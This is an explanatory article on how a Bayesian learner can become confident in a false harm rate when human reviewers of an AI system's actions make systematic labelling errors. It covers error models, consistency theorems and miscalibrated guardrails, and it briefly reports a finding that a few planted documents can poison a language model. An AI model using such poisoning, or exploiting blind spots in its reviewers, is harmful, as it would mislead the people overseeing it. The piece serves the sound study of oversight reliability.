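# When Bayesian learning from genuine but partly wrong data reaches false conclusions

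## Bayesian learning and the kinds of error in data

Bayesian learning is a way of drawing conclusions from data. The learner, which may be a person or a computer program, starts by assigning a probability to each of a set of hypotheses. As data arrive, the learner raises the probability of the hypotheses under which those data were likely and lowers the rest. The method goes back to Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace in the eighteenth century and is now widely used in statistics, medicine and machine learning.

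Much of the appeal of Bayesian learning comes from a proof that, under fairly broad conditions, a learner with enough data reaches the truth. These conditions apply to the data as well as the learner, and real data contain errors. Instruments drift, clerks make mistakes, and people tend to misremember what they ate in ways that flatter them. Some errors do no lasting damage as data accumulate, but others leave the learner nearly certain of something false, and more data only make it more certain. Knowing which errors have this effect matters in practice because some proposals for making AI systems safe rely on a Bayesian learner's probability that an action will do harm.

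### Bayes' rule and a small update

The prior is the set of probabilities that the learner gives to its hypotheses before it sees the data. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data actually recorded. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, the probabilities of the hypotheses after the data. With only two hypotheses, A and B, the rescaling drops out if one works in odds:

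P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

That is, the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

*On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2015) gives a simple example. A bag holds 102 coins, of which 101 are fair and one is a trick coin that always lands heads. Someone picks a coin at random, flips it ten times and gets ten heads. The prior odds that this is the trick coin are 1 to 101. The trick coin gives ten heads with probability 1 and a fair coin with probability 1/1,024, so the likelihood ratio is 1,024. The posterior odds are then 1,024 to 101, or about ten to one, a probability of 0.91.

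A learner can recover from a badly wrong prior. Suppose the learner thinks the bag holds a million coins. After ten heads it gives the trick coin only about one chance in a thousand, but after thirty heads the odds are more than a thousand to one in favour. As Owhadi and colleagues point out, the learner still reaches the right answer in the limit of many flips. But if the prior is exactly zero, no number of heads can raise it, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero.

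### The reviewers

Suppose an AI system performs many actions, such as sending messages or changing files, and one in ten does harm, so the true harm rate is 0.10. Human reviewers label each action "harmful" or "harmless", and a Bayesian learner estimates the harm rate from these labels.

Suppose first that the reviewers make no mistakes and that the learner considers only two harm rates, 0.10 and 0.05, at even odds. Each "harmful" record doubles the odds in favour of 0.10, since 0.10/0.05 = 2. Each "harmless" record lowers them slightly, by a factor of 0.90/0.95. After 100 records, 10 of them marked "harmful", the odds are 2¹⁰ × (0.90/0.95)⁹⁰, or about 7.9 to 1, and the learner gives the true rate, 0.10, a probability of 0.89. After 1,000 records in the same proportion, the odds are roughly 930 million to 1.

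Confidence grows this fast because the evidence from each record multiplies the odds. When the true rate is 0.10, each record adds on average 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.95), or about 0.021, to the natural logarithm of the odds. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood lost per record when one distribution is used in place of the one that generates the data. A thousand records add about 21 on average.

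### The record and the fact

Real reviewers make mistakes, and one may write "harmless" about an action that did harm. The learner observed only that the reviewer wrote "harmless". If it updates as though it had observed that the action was harmless, it adds to its evidence something nobody observed. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds the distinction between making a claim and the claim being true into its proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to predict without pursuing goals. In that system, a record of a claim means only that someone made the claim.

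The error model connects the record to the fact. It is the part of the likelihood that describes how a record can differ from what it reports. For the reviewers two numbers are enough: the miss rate m, which is the share of harmful actions that they record as harmless, and the false-alarm rate f, which is the share of harmless actions that they record as harmful. If h is the true harm rate, the probability that a record reads "harmful" is

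r = h × (1 − m) + (1 − h) × f

If the reviewers are perfect, m and f are both zero and r equals h. A learner that counts the "harmful" records without an error model in effect assumes that both m and f are zero.

### Forgery, random error and systematic error

Sometimes data are wrong because someone has deliberately corrupted them. An attacker might add invented records to the reviewers' file or remove inconvenient ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of planted documents needed to attack a language model hardly grows with the size of its training set.

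Genuine data come from a real process of observation or reporting, and nobody has forged them or picked them to mislead the learner. This definition depends on how the data were produced, so a genuine record may be false, as when an honest reviewer makes a mistake, and a record invented by an attacker may be accurate by chance. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) similarly distinguishes poisoning attacks from noise, and lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines and failing sensors as the ordinary causes of wrong labels.

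How accurate a learner can become depends heavily on whether the errors in its data are random or chosen by an adversary. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the known limits for programs that learn to classify examples. If each label flips independently with the same probability, below one half, many efficient algorithms can still reach any desired accuracy. If an adversary can replace a randomly selected share η of the examples, then under mild conditions no deterministic rule can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η). If the adversary sees the whole data set first and chooses which examples to corrupt, the limit is 2η. At 10% corruption, these limits are about 11% and 20%, and more data do not lower them.

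These are worst cases, and genuine data contain no opponent. This may be less reassuring than it seems, because reviewers who all lean the same way can unintentionally cause some of the same harm as an opponent.

Errors in genuine data therefore need their own classification, and there is one in measurement science. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines systematic error as error that stays constant or varies predictably when the same measurement is repeated. Random error varies unpredictably, and JCGM notes that its average is usually assumed to be zero. Averaging repeated measurements therefore reduces random error but not systematic error.

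Diet surveys contain both kinds of error. The US National Cancer Institute's Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program explains in *Types of Measurement Error* that people eat differently from day to day, so one day's report is a rough guide to what someone usually eats, and averaging reports from several days gives a better estimate. But people who eat a lot also tend to under-report and people who eat little tend to over-report, and this bias recurs when they are asked again. To remove it, researchers need an unbiased reference measure, such as a biomarker, and such biomarkers exist for only a few components of diet.

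These definitions need some adapting because a reviewer's verdict is a category, not a quantity. IUPAC, the international chemistry union, has done this for laboratory work. Its term *examination error* applies to a single verdict, which either matches the reference value or does not, while *systematic examination error* applies to the examining system together with its procedure. One wrong record therefore cannot show that the error is systematic. Detecting systematic error requires comparing many records with the right answers.

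Suppose two groups of reviewers label actions, 10% of which are harmful. The first group is tired and presses the wrong button on 5% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, so m = f = 0.05. The second group follows guidelines that overlook a whole type of harm, such as slow leaks of private data. These reviewers miss half of the harmful actions and raise no false alarms, so m = 0.5 and f = 0. The formula gives 14% "harmful" records for the first group and 5% for the second.

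Random slips raise the recorded rate to 14% because there are nine harmless actions to mislabel for every harmful one. A learner that knows the slip rate can work back to the true rate of 0.10. It can also correct a known bias. If told that m = 0.5, it would double the recorded 5%, and JCGM allows for correcting a known systematic error in the same way. A consistent bias is dangerous when the error model leaves it out.

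### What Doob and Schwartz proved

Statisticians call a posterior consistent if, as records accumulate, the probability it puts within any given distance of the truth, however small, approaches 1. If the reviewers are again perfect and the learner starts with every harm rate between 0 and 1 equally likely, then after 1,000 records with 100 marked "harmful", about 95% of the posterior lies within 0.02 of the true rate. After 10,000 records with the same proportion marked "harmful", about 95% lies within 0.006.

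Joseph Doob gave the first general theorem of this kind in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) sets out the theorem's assumptions. The data must be independent draws from one of the distributions in the learner's model. Different hypotheses must predict different data (identifiability). A technical condition must also hold so that the probabilities are well defined. Under these assumptions, the posterior is consistent for every possible truth outside a set to which the prior gives probability zero.

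Critics of that exception point out that a learner that puts its whole prior on one hypothesis satisfies the theorem, yet is wrong whenever any other hypothesis is true. Miller thinks this misses the point, since a sensibly spread prior makes the exceptional set negligible for models with finitely many unknowns. He concedes that the theorem can't be used to determine whether any particular truth is in that set, and that the set can be very large when there are infinitely many unknowns.

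In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz found conditions that remove the exception. As Kleijn (2016) states them in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, the true distribution must again be in the model, and the data must again be independent draws from that distribution. With enough data, some statistical test must be able to distinguish the truth from everything outside a given neighbourhood of it. The prior must also give some probability to hypotheses arbitrarily close to the truth, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The posterior then concentrates on that particular truth. The condition on the prior is not necessary, since Kleijn gives a model in which no prior can meet it but the posterior is still consistent.

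When data contain errors, the key assumption in both Doob's and Schwartz's theorems is realizability, which means that one of the learner's hypotheses correctly describes how the data arise, including the errors. Including the true harm rate among the hypotheses is not enough. For example, a learner might consider every harm rate but assume that the reviewers are perfect, when in fact they miss half of all harm. If the true harm rate is 0.10, the learner's hypothesis with that rate predicts that 10% of records will say "harmful", but only 5% do. The hypothesis "harm rate 0.05, perfect reviewers" predicts the records exactly, so the posterior concentrates there. The theorems still hold for the distribution of records, which the learner predicts correctly even though it reaches the wrong harm rate.

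In other cases no hypothesis matches even the frequencies, and the posterior typically settles on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real source. Checking usually reveals a gross mismatch. But Owhadi and colleagues say that one usually cannot be sure that a model contains the truth.

A very wide set of hypotheses makes realizability easier to believe. Bengio and colleagues explicitly require realizability, and support it by allowing any causal model that someone could write in natural language, mathematics or computer code. Presumably one of these models does describe the reviewers, including their bad guidelines. However, widening the set can reduce identifiability. For example, a harm rate of 0.10 with half the harm missed and a harm rate of 0.05 with none missed both yield 5% "harmful" records. If the learner has only the verdicts, only the prior can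 separate these two hypotheses.

### Being wrong and being unsure

From here on, a wrong conclusion means a high posterior probability on something false. A learner that gives 0.05 and 0.10 equal probability has not reached one. Because it is unsure, it has reason to ask for more records or to treat the action as possibly harmful in the meantime. A learner that gives 0.05 a probability of 99.9% lacks that reason for caution.

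Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even an exact posterior can be mistaken, and name misspecification, insufficient data and a bad prior as causes. Insufficient data is by far the least serious of these. Suppose 10% of actions are harmful, but perfect reviewers record 100 actions and by bad luck only five are harmful (the chance of five or fewer is about 6%). A learner that began with even odds between rates of 10% and 5% now gives the false 5% rate a probability of 0.84, but more records will very probably correct this.

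Strong confidence in the false rate is rarer still. When the true hypothesis generates the data, the likelihood ratio of the false hypothesis to the true one averages exactly one, so it can reach 99 at most one time in 99. A learner who starts with even odds on two hypotheses, one of them true, will therefore be 99% sure of the false one in no more than about 1% of cases at any given number of records.

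The limit holds only if the learner has the right account of how the records arise. If reviewers miss half of all harm, 1,000 records will contain about 50 marked "harmful". A learner that assumes perfect reviewers will then reach odds of about 18 million to 1 for the false rate, even without bad luck. Another 1,000 records of the same kind would square those odds.

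## Random errors whose rate is known

If the learner knows the reviewers' miss rate and false-alarm rate, and their mistakes are independent, it can find the true harm rate even when most of the records marked "harmful" are wrong, though it needs more records than it would if every label were correct.

### Working back to the true rate

Suppose the reviewers miss 20% of harmful actions and raise a false alarm on 20% of harmless ones, so m = f = 0.2. One action in ten does harm, as before. Of every 100 records, about 8 correctly report harm and 18 are false alarms, so the recorded rate r is 0.26. Solving the earlier formula for the true rate gives

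h = (r − f) / (1 − m − f)

and (0.26 − 0.20)/0.60 is 0.10. The subtraction takes out the "harmful" records that the reviewers would produce even if nothing did harm. The division corrects for a compressed scale, since r only runs from f to 1 − m as h runs from 0 to 1.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

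A Bayesian learner gets the same result through the likelihood. These reviewers can be expected to mark 26% of records "harmful" if the harm rate is 0.10, and 23% if it is 0.05. Each "harmful" record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 0.10 by 0.26/0.23, or 1.13, while one from a perfect reviewer would double them. The formula returns a negative harm rate when fewer than 20 of 100 records are marked "harmful", which happens by chance about 7% of the time. Lee and colleagues cut off the impossible part of their intervals, whereas a Bayesian prior gives negative rates no probability.

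All this assumes that m + f is less than 1. If the sum is 1, then r equals f whatever the true harm rate is, so the records contain no information about that rate. A reviewer who writes "harmless" every time has m = 1 and f = 0. This reviewer is right about 90% of actions, but the learner's posterior will never move from its prior. The posterior also stays at the prior if the reviewer marks a random 30% of actions "harmful" (m = 0.7, f = 0.3).

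When m + f is above 1, a lower harm rate produces a larger share of "harmful" records. With m = f = 0.8, 74% of records are labelled "harmful" if the harm rate is 0.10, and 77% if it is 0.05. A learner that knows the error rates can reverse every label and do as well as it would with m = f = 0.2. But if the harm rate is 0.10 and the learner wrongly believes that both error rates are 0.2, it will conclude that 90% of actions do harm.

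### The cost in records

With n records, the variance of the corrected estimate is

r(1 − r) / [n(1 − m − f)²]

For perfect reviewers this is 0.09/n when h = 0.10. For reviewers with m = f = 0.2 it is about 0.534/n, so the learner needs about six times as many records for the same precision. The false alarms make the count of "harmful" records roughly twice as variable, and the division by 0.6² multiplies the variance by another 2.8. The cost climbs steeply as the error rates approach one half:

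| Miss rate and false-alarm rate | Recorded rate when h = 0.10 | Records needed, relative to perfect reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 14% | 1.7 |
| 0.20 | 26% | 5.9 |
| 0.40 | 42% | 68 |
| 0.45 | 46% | 276 |

The exact factor depends on the question. Suppose the learner is trying to tell a true harm rate of 0.10 from one of 0.05. With m = f = 0.2, each record adds about 0.0025 on average to the log odds for the true rate, compared with 0.021 with perfect reviewers, so the learner needs about eight times as many records. The odds for the true rate are only about 12 to 1 after 1,000 typical records, but about 50 billion to 1 after 10,000.

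These figures are calculated as if m and f were known exactly. In practice someone has to estimate them by checking a sample of records against the right answers, and Lee and colleagues include the resulting uncertainty in their variance formula. If the false-alarm rate of 0.2 comes from a check of 200 harmless actions, the estimated harm rate has a standard error of about 0.04, which is large when the true rate is 0.10. Collecting more unchecked records does not reduce this uncertainty.

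### A learner that ignores the errors

Now suppose the learner takes every label at face value and estimates the chance of harm separately for each type of action. Let both error rates equal e (symmetric noise). If a type of action does harm with probability p, its records say "harmful" with probability

p′ = e + (1 − 2e)p

which is the same as p′ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). The noise shrinks every probability towards one half. As long as e is below one half, it never carries a probability across to the other side. With e = 0.2, a type of action that does harm 90% of the time appears to do so 74% of the time, and one that does harm 1% of the time appears to do so 20.6% of the time.

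If the learner only has to identify the more probable label, it can ignore the noise and still be right in the long run. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) calls this property immunity.

A guardrail, meaning a check that blocks an action when its estimated risk of harm is too high, uses the probability itself. If the learner has ignored symmetric errors of 20%, all its estimates will lie between 20% and 80%, so a guardrail that blocks everything above 5% will block every action, and one set at 85% will block none. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives the general rule. Applying a threshold t to the true probability requires comparing the recorded probability with t + e(1 − 2t), where e is the error rate. For t = 5% and e = 20%, the adjusted threshold is 23%. No adjustment is needed only when t is one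 half.

Ignoring the noise is cautious when it exaggerates a risk, but it can also understate one, depending on the two error rates. The errors pull the recorded rate towards f/(m + f). Lee and colleagues show that the face-value estimate is too high when the true rate is below this point and too low when it is above. At this point the errors cancel. If m = 0.45 and f = 0.05, for example, a true rate of 10% is recorded as 10%, even though the reviewers miss nearly half of the harm. If reviewers miss harm but never raise false alarms, f = 0 and every estimate is too low.

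### Theorems on learning from noisy labels

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied a learner that looks for a yes-or-no rule, such as "an action is harmful if it deletes a file". They made the following assumptions:

- The learner sees cases drawn independently at random, with no errors in the cases themselves.
- Each label flips independently, with the same probability e, which is below one half.
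- The true rule is on a finite list of N candidates.

Angluin and Laird proved that the learner can then pick the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. With enough examples, this rule will very probably be wrong on no more than any chosen share of cases. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of N and with a power of 1/(1 − 2e), where e can be an upper bound on the error rate. If the learner isn't given such a bound, it can estimate one from the data.

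The proof compares how often the true rule and a false rule disagree with the labels. The true rule disagrees only when a label is wrong, which happens at rate e. A rule that is wrong on a share d of cases disagrees at rate e + d(1 − 2e), which is higher whenever e is below one half. But finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be impractically slow, even for some very simple kinds of rule.

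A Bayesian learner that knows e favours the same rule. Each disagreement divides a rule's likelihood by (1 − e)/e compared with an agreement, which is a factor of 4 when e = 0.2. But if the learner sets e to zero, one disagreement gives a rule a likelihood of zero, so a single mistake by a reviewer permanently eliminates the true rule.

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues extended the theory to unequal error rates in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). They assume that examples are independent, that the chance of a label being flipped depends only on the true label, and that m and f are known, with m + f < 1. They add that in practice the correction can be tuned without knowing the rates. Their first method changes the penalty for a wrong prediction so that its average over the reviewers' errors equals the penalty under the true labels.

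Suppose m = f = 0.2, the learner predicts "harmful", and the ordinary penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The corrected penalty is −1/3 if the action is recorded as "harmful" and 4/3 if it is recorded as "harmless". For an action that really did harm, the average corrected penalty is 0.8 × (−1/3) + 0.2 × 4/3 = 0. For a harmless action, it is 0.2 × (−1/3) + 0.8 × 4/3 = 1. These averages equal the penalties that perfect labels would give. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a correction of this kind when automatic checkers reward a language model's answers and sometimes misjudge them.

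The second method of Natarajan and colleagues corrects for unequal error rates, which can make the less probable true label the more common recorded one. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of harmful actions at random and raise no false alarms. A type of action that does harm 80% of the time is then labeled "harmful" only 48% of the time, and a learner that ignores the errors will call it harmless. Weighting mistakes on the two recorded labels differently corrects the dividing line between them. With corrections of these two kinds, the learners reached over 88% accuracy on an artificial data set with 40% of the labels corrupted.

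### Errors that depend on the case

These theorems assume, among other things, that error rates stay the same from case to case. This condition is the most likely to fail first, because people make more mistakes on hard cases than on easy ones. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) tested it on CIFAR-100N, a set of photographs in 100 classes labeled by human annotators. The test rejected the hypothesis that errors were unrelated to the features of the individual picture, although that assumption was adequate for around 50 of the classes.

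Menon and colleagues prove that if the error rate varies by case, but is the same for both labels and always below one half, the more probable label for each case is still the more probable one in the recorded data. But the variation can distort estimated probabilities. If one type of action does harm 2% of the time and is confusing to review, with e = 0.20, while another does harm 15% of the time and is easy to review, with e = 0.02, the records will show 21% harm for the first type and 16% for the second. A guardrail that blocks above 20% will stop the safer type and let the more dangerous one through.

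If the error rate exceeds one half for some cases, a Bayesian learner can favour the wrong rule even when the average error rate is below one half. In an example from Angluin and Laird, every case is positive. A rare kind makes up 10% of cases and is mislabelled 60% of the time, while the common kind is mislabelled 48% of the time, so the average error rate is 49.2%. The true rule, "all cases are positive", disagrees with 49.2% of labels, but the false rule, "only the common kind is positive", disagrees with 47.2%. A Bayesian learner that applies the correct average error rate to every case will favour the false rule by about 600 to 1 after 10,000 typical records, and by about 360,000 to 1 after 20,000.

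Zhu and colleagues show that when the errors make the wrong label more probable than the right one, no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee the right answer without further assumptions. If the goal is to pick the right label, ignoring the noise is then close to the best strategy in the worst case.

A learner that knows the error rates for each kind of case can still correct each kind separately. But m + f must then be below 1 for every kind, not just on average, as *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) also requires. The reviewers whose guidelines overlook leaks of private data miss half of all harm overall, but they miss every leak. Doubling their recorded rate gives the right total as long as leaks make up half of the harm. If leaks grow to 80% of the harm and the true rate stays at 10%, the reviewers record 2% and the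 doubled figure is 4%.

Studies commonly apply one pair of error rates to all their data. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), the language model GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. In a test, it recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these rates to correct results for 65,704 pairs, and it lists the assumption of constant rates as a limitation.

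*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how much this assumption can matter. The model Mistral Large graded biology answers from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Its grades were far more informative for Qwen, with 1 − m − f at 0.38, than for Gemma, at 0.09. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting them with one shared pair of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Using separate rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Lee and colleagues had shown that the correction still works when the mix of cases changes if the judge's error rates depend only on the true answer. Mistral Large's error rates also depended on which model it was grading.

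Error rates can also depend on how common harm is. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of trials with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and security officers show the effect too, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) calls it stubborn. The evidence for diagnostic tests is more mixed. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a review of 23 meta-analyses found a significant link between a test's accuracy and the condition's prevalence in only one in three of them.

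The size of the effect may well differ for reviewers reading logs of an AI system's actions, since that task differs from searching X-ray images. But if the effect did carry over, testing reviewers on a convenient batch in which half the actions are harmful would give the wrong miss rate for real work. Suppose that one action in a hundred is harmful in practice, and that reviewers never raise false alarms but miss 10% of harmful actions in the test and 40% in practice. They will record a harm rate of 0.6%, and correcting it with the test's miss rate will raise it only to 0.67%, a third below the true rate.

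## Systematic errors that the model leaves out

Suppose now that the reviewers miss 40% of harmful actions and raise no false alarms, but the learner's error model sets their miss rate to zero. One action in ten still does harm, so the reviewers mark 6% of actions as harmful. None of the learner's hypotheses combines the true harm rate with the true miss rate. As records accumulate, the posterior settles on a harm rate of 6%, because perfect reviewers would produce these records if 6% of actions did harm.

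In both cases the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis that best predicts the records, even though that hypothesis is false about the actions. For a short list of hypotheses, this can be proved in general with little more than the law of large numbers, which states that the average of many independent draws from one source approaches its expected value.

### Why the best-fitting hypothesis wins

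Take two hypotheses, A and B, and write A(x) and B(x) for the probabilities that they give to a record x. Each record multiplies the odds by A(x)/B(x), so after n records

ln(posterior odds of A to B) = ln(prior odds) + Σ ln[A(x)/B(x)]

where the sum runs over the records. Now divide both sides by n. The prior odds are a fixed number, so their contribution shrinks towards zero, and what remains is an average over the records. If the records are independent draws from a source that produces x with probability q(x), this average approaches its expected value:

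(1/n) × ln(posterior odds of A to B) → Σ q(x) ln[A(x)/B(x)]

where the sum now runs over the possible records. Since A(x)/B(x) equals q(x)/B(x) divided by q(x)/A(x), the right-hand side is the difference between the Kullback–Leibler divergences of B and A from the real source:

Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/B(x)] − Σ q(x) ln[q(x)/A(x)] = D(B) − D(A)

If D(A) is smaller than D(B), the log odds for A over B grow in proportion to n, so the odds grow exponentially. The same comparison holds for every pair in a finite list of hypotheses, so the probability of the hypothesis with the smallest D approaches 1. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) gives this derivation for investors who learn how likely different market outcomes are.

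If one hypothesis matches the source exactly, its divergence is zero and the learner converges on it, as in the consistency theorems. If none does, the learner converges on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, and confidence in it still grows exponentially. The calculation uses only q, the distribution of the records, so the facts behind the records matter only through their effect on q.

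Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a set of hypotheses that he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the truth when the model is correct, but it can contain several hypotheses when the model is wrong, and the posterior need not settle on one of them. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior converges on a single point, again without assuming that the model is correct. He found that this happens under mild assumptions for exponential models, a family that includes models of simple yes-or-no records like the reviewers'.

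A learner that considers every harm rate between 0 and 1 has infinitely many hypotheses. Comparing them two at a time is no longer enough, because some of them might fit well by chance at any stage. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* that the posterior still concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest divergence if two main conditions hold. The prior must give enough probability to hypotheses close to the best one, and the set of hypotheses must not be too complex, measured by the number of small pieces needed to cover it. The reviewers' model easily meets both conditions because it has a single unknown. Some much richer models don't meet them, and their posterior may never concentrate near the best available hypothesis.

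### The truth drops out of the interval

The table below describes a learner that starts with a flat prior, which treats every harm rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. In each row, exactly 6% of records are labeled "harmful". The last column gives the distance between the posterior mean and the true rate of 0.10, in posterior standard deviations.

| Records | Marked "harmful" | 95% interval for the harm rate | Distance to the truth |
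|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.028 to 0.125 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.047 to 0.076 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 0.056 to 0.065 | 17 |

After 100 records, the learner still gives about an 11% probability to harm rates of 0.10 or more, and its interval includes the true rate. After 10,000 records, it has almost no uncertainty left, and the true rate is far outside the interval. The bias stays at 0.04 throughout, but the interval, which at first happened to be wide enough to cover it, has narrowed around the wrong value.

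A smaller bias takes longer to have this effect. The 95% interval typically excludes the true rate after about 200 records if reviewers miss 40% of harm, about 3,500 if they miss 10%, and about 350,000 if they miss 1%. When a small bias is cut to a tenth, it takes about a hundred times as many records for the interval to exclude the true rate. By then the interval is also very narrow, so the learner may be confident in an estimate that is wrong by too little to matter, such as 0.099 instead of 0.1 when reviewers miss 1% of harm.

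A bad prior usually does less lasting damage than a wrong likelihood. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that in models with finitely many unknowns the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, whereas more data generally cannot correct a wrong likelihood. He also declines to say whether the data or the model is at fault when the two disagree. The reviewers' case supports this, since one could blame the reviewers for missing harm or the learner for assuming they catch it, and correcting either would solve the problem.

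The effect of a small mismatch depends on what the learner uses its beliefs for. Easley and colleagues compare a Bayesian investor with a "no-regret" investor, who assumes nothing about how outcomes arise but follows a rule whose average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks to zero. If the Bayesian's hypotheses include the true distribution of outcomes, the Bayesian drives the no-regret investor out of the market. If even the closest hypothesis differs from the true distribution, by however small a margin, the Bayesian's share of the wealth eventually falls to zero, because the losses from betting on slightly wrong odds accumulate.

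This kind of competition would not reveal the error of the learner that trusts the reviewers. It predicts that 6% of records will be marked "harmful", and 6% are, so a bookmaker taking bets on the reviewers' next verdict would have no edge over it. Only someone who could bet on whether the actions really did harm would win money from it.

### Why the interval can also have the wrong width

In the table, the learner's intervals are about the right width for the recorded rate. If one repeatedly drew 10,000 records from this source, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain 0.06. The intervals are wrong only if read as estimates of harm. A wrong model can also make intervals too narrow or too wide even for the value on which the posterior settles.

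Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior of a correct, smooth model with finitely many unknowns approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable. Its spread matches how much the estimate would vary between data sets, so a 95% credible interval contains the truth in about 95% of data sets. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) extends the theorem to wrong models. The posterior is still approximately normal and shrinks to the value with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, but its spread may no longer match the real variation in the estimate.

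The width of the posterior depends on the curvature of the average log-likelihood, which measures how quickly the fit gets worse away from the best value. The real variation in the estimate also depends on how much the slope of the log-likelihood at that value varies from record to record. In a model with one unknown, if V is the curvature and L is the variance of the slope, the posterior variance for n records is about 1/(nV), while the variance of the estimate is about L/(nV²). These variances agree when the model is correct, because L then equals V, but they generally differ when it is wrong.

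In a simple example from Kleijn and van der Vaart, a learner estimates a mean from n measurements and assumes that their variance is 1, when it is really σ². Its 95% interval extends 1.96/√n on either side of the sample mean, but it should extend 1.96σ/√n. The supposed 95% interval contains the true mean only about 67% of the time if σ is 2, and more than 99.9% of the time if σ is one half. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, stress that the actual coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level.

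The same can happen if the reviewers differ from one another. Suppose each batch of 100 records comes from a single reviewer, and half of the reviewers miss 20% of harm while the other half miss 60%. The average miss rate is still 40% and the average recorded rate is still 6%. But the careful reviewers mark about eight records per batch and the careless ones about four, so the batches vary more than they would if every record were an independent draw at 6%. The variance of the count per batch is about 9.6, compared with 5.6 under the learner's model. The learner's 95% interval will therefore contain 0.06 only about 87% of the time.

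Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, propose a modified posterior whose intervals contain the best-fitting value at the stated rate. Wu and Martin compare four methods of tempering, which means raising the likelihood to a power. Only one of the four chooses the power to try to give intervals their stated coverage. In the reviewers' case the best-fitting value is 0.06, so even an interval with perfect coverage of that value would leave the learner wrong about harm. To reach 0.10 after 10,000 records, the interval would have to be more than eight times as wide.

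### When a falsehood overtakes the truth

So far the learner has been free to choose any harm rate. Suppose instead that it considers only two, 0.02 and 0.10, at even odds, and still trusts the reviewers completely. The true rate is 0.10. Each "harmful" record multiplies the odds in favour of 0.10 by five, and each "harmless" record multiplies them by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92. If a share r of the records say "harmful", the average change in the log odds per record is

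r × ln(0.10/0.02) + (1 − r) × ln(0.90/0.98) = 1.609r − 0.085(1 − r)

This is positive, and so favours the truth, when r is above about 0.0503. Since r = 0.10 × (1 − m), the learner reaches the right answer if the reviewers miss less than about 49.7% of harm.

The learner quickly becomes certain on either side of this tipping point. With 40% of harm missed, 1,000 typical records include 60 marked "harmful", and the odds are about 15 million to 1 in favor of the true rate. With 60% missed, they include 40, and the odds are about 35 million to 1 in favor of the false one. Someone who saw only the learner's posterior would find nearly the same confidence in both cases.

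The tipping point is below 0.06, the midpoint between 0.02 and 0.10. A recorded rate of 0.055 is numerically closer to 0.02, but the learner will choose 0.10 because Kullback–Leibler divergence measures closeness by likelihood. A "harmful" record is strong evidence against a rate of 0.02, under which such records are rare, so it takes many "harmless" records to outweigh it.

If the reviewers miss exactly half of the harm, the recorded rate is 0.05, and the two hypotheses fit almost equally badly. Even so, after 1,000 records there is about a 72% chance that the learner will be more than 99% sure of one rate or the other, and which one depends largely on luck. Exactly 50 records marked "harmful" would leave the odds near even, at about 1.5 to 1 for the false rate. But the number marked "harmful" typically varies by about seven in either direction, and each "harmless" record replaced by a "harmful"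 one multiplies the odds in favor of the true rate by 5.4.

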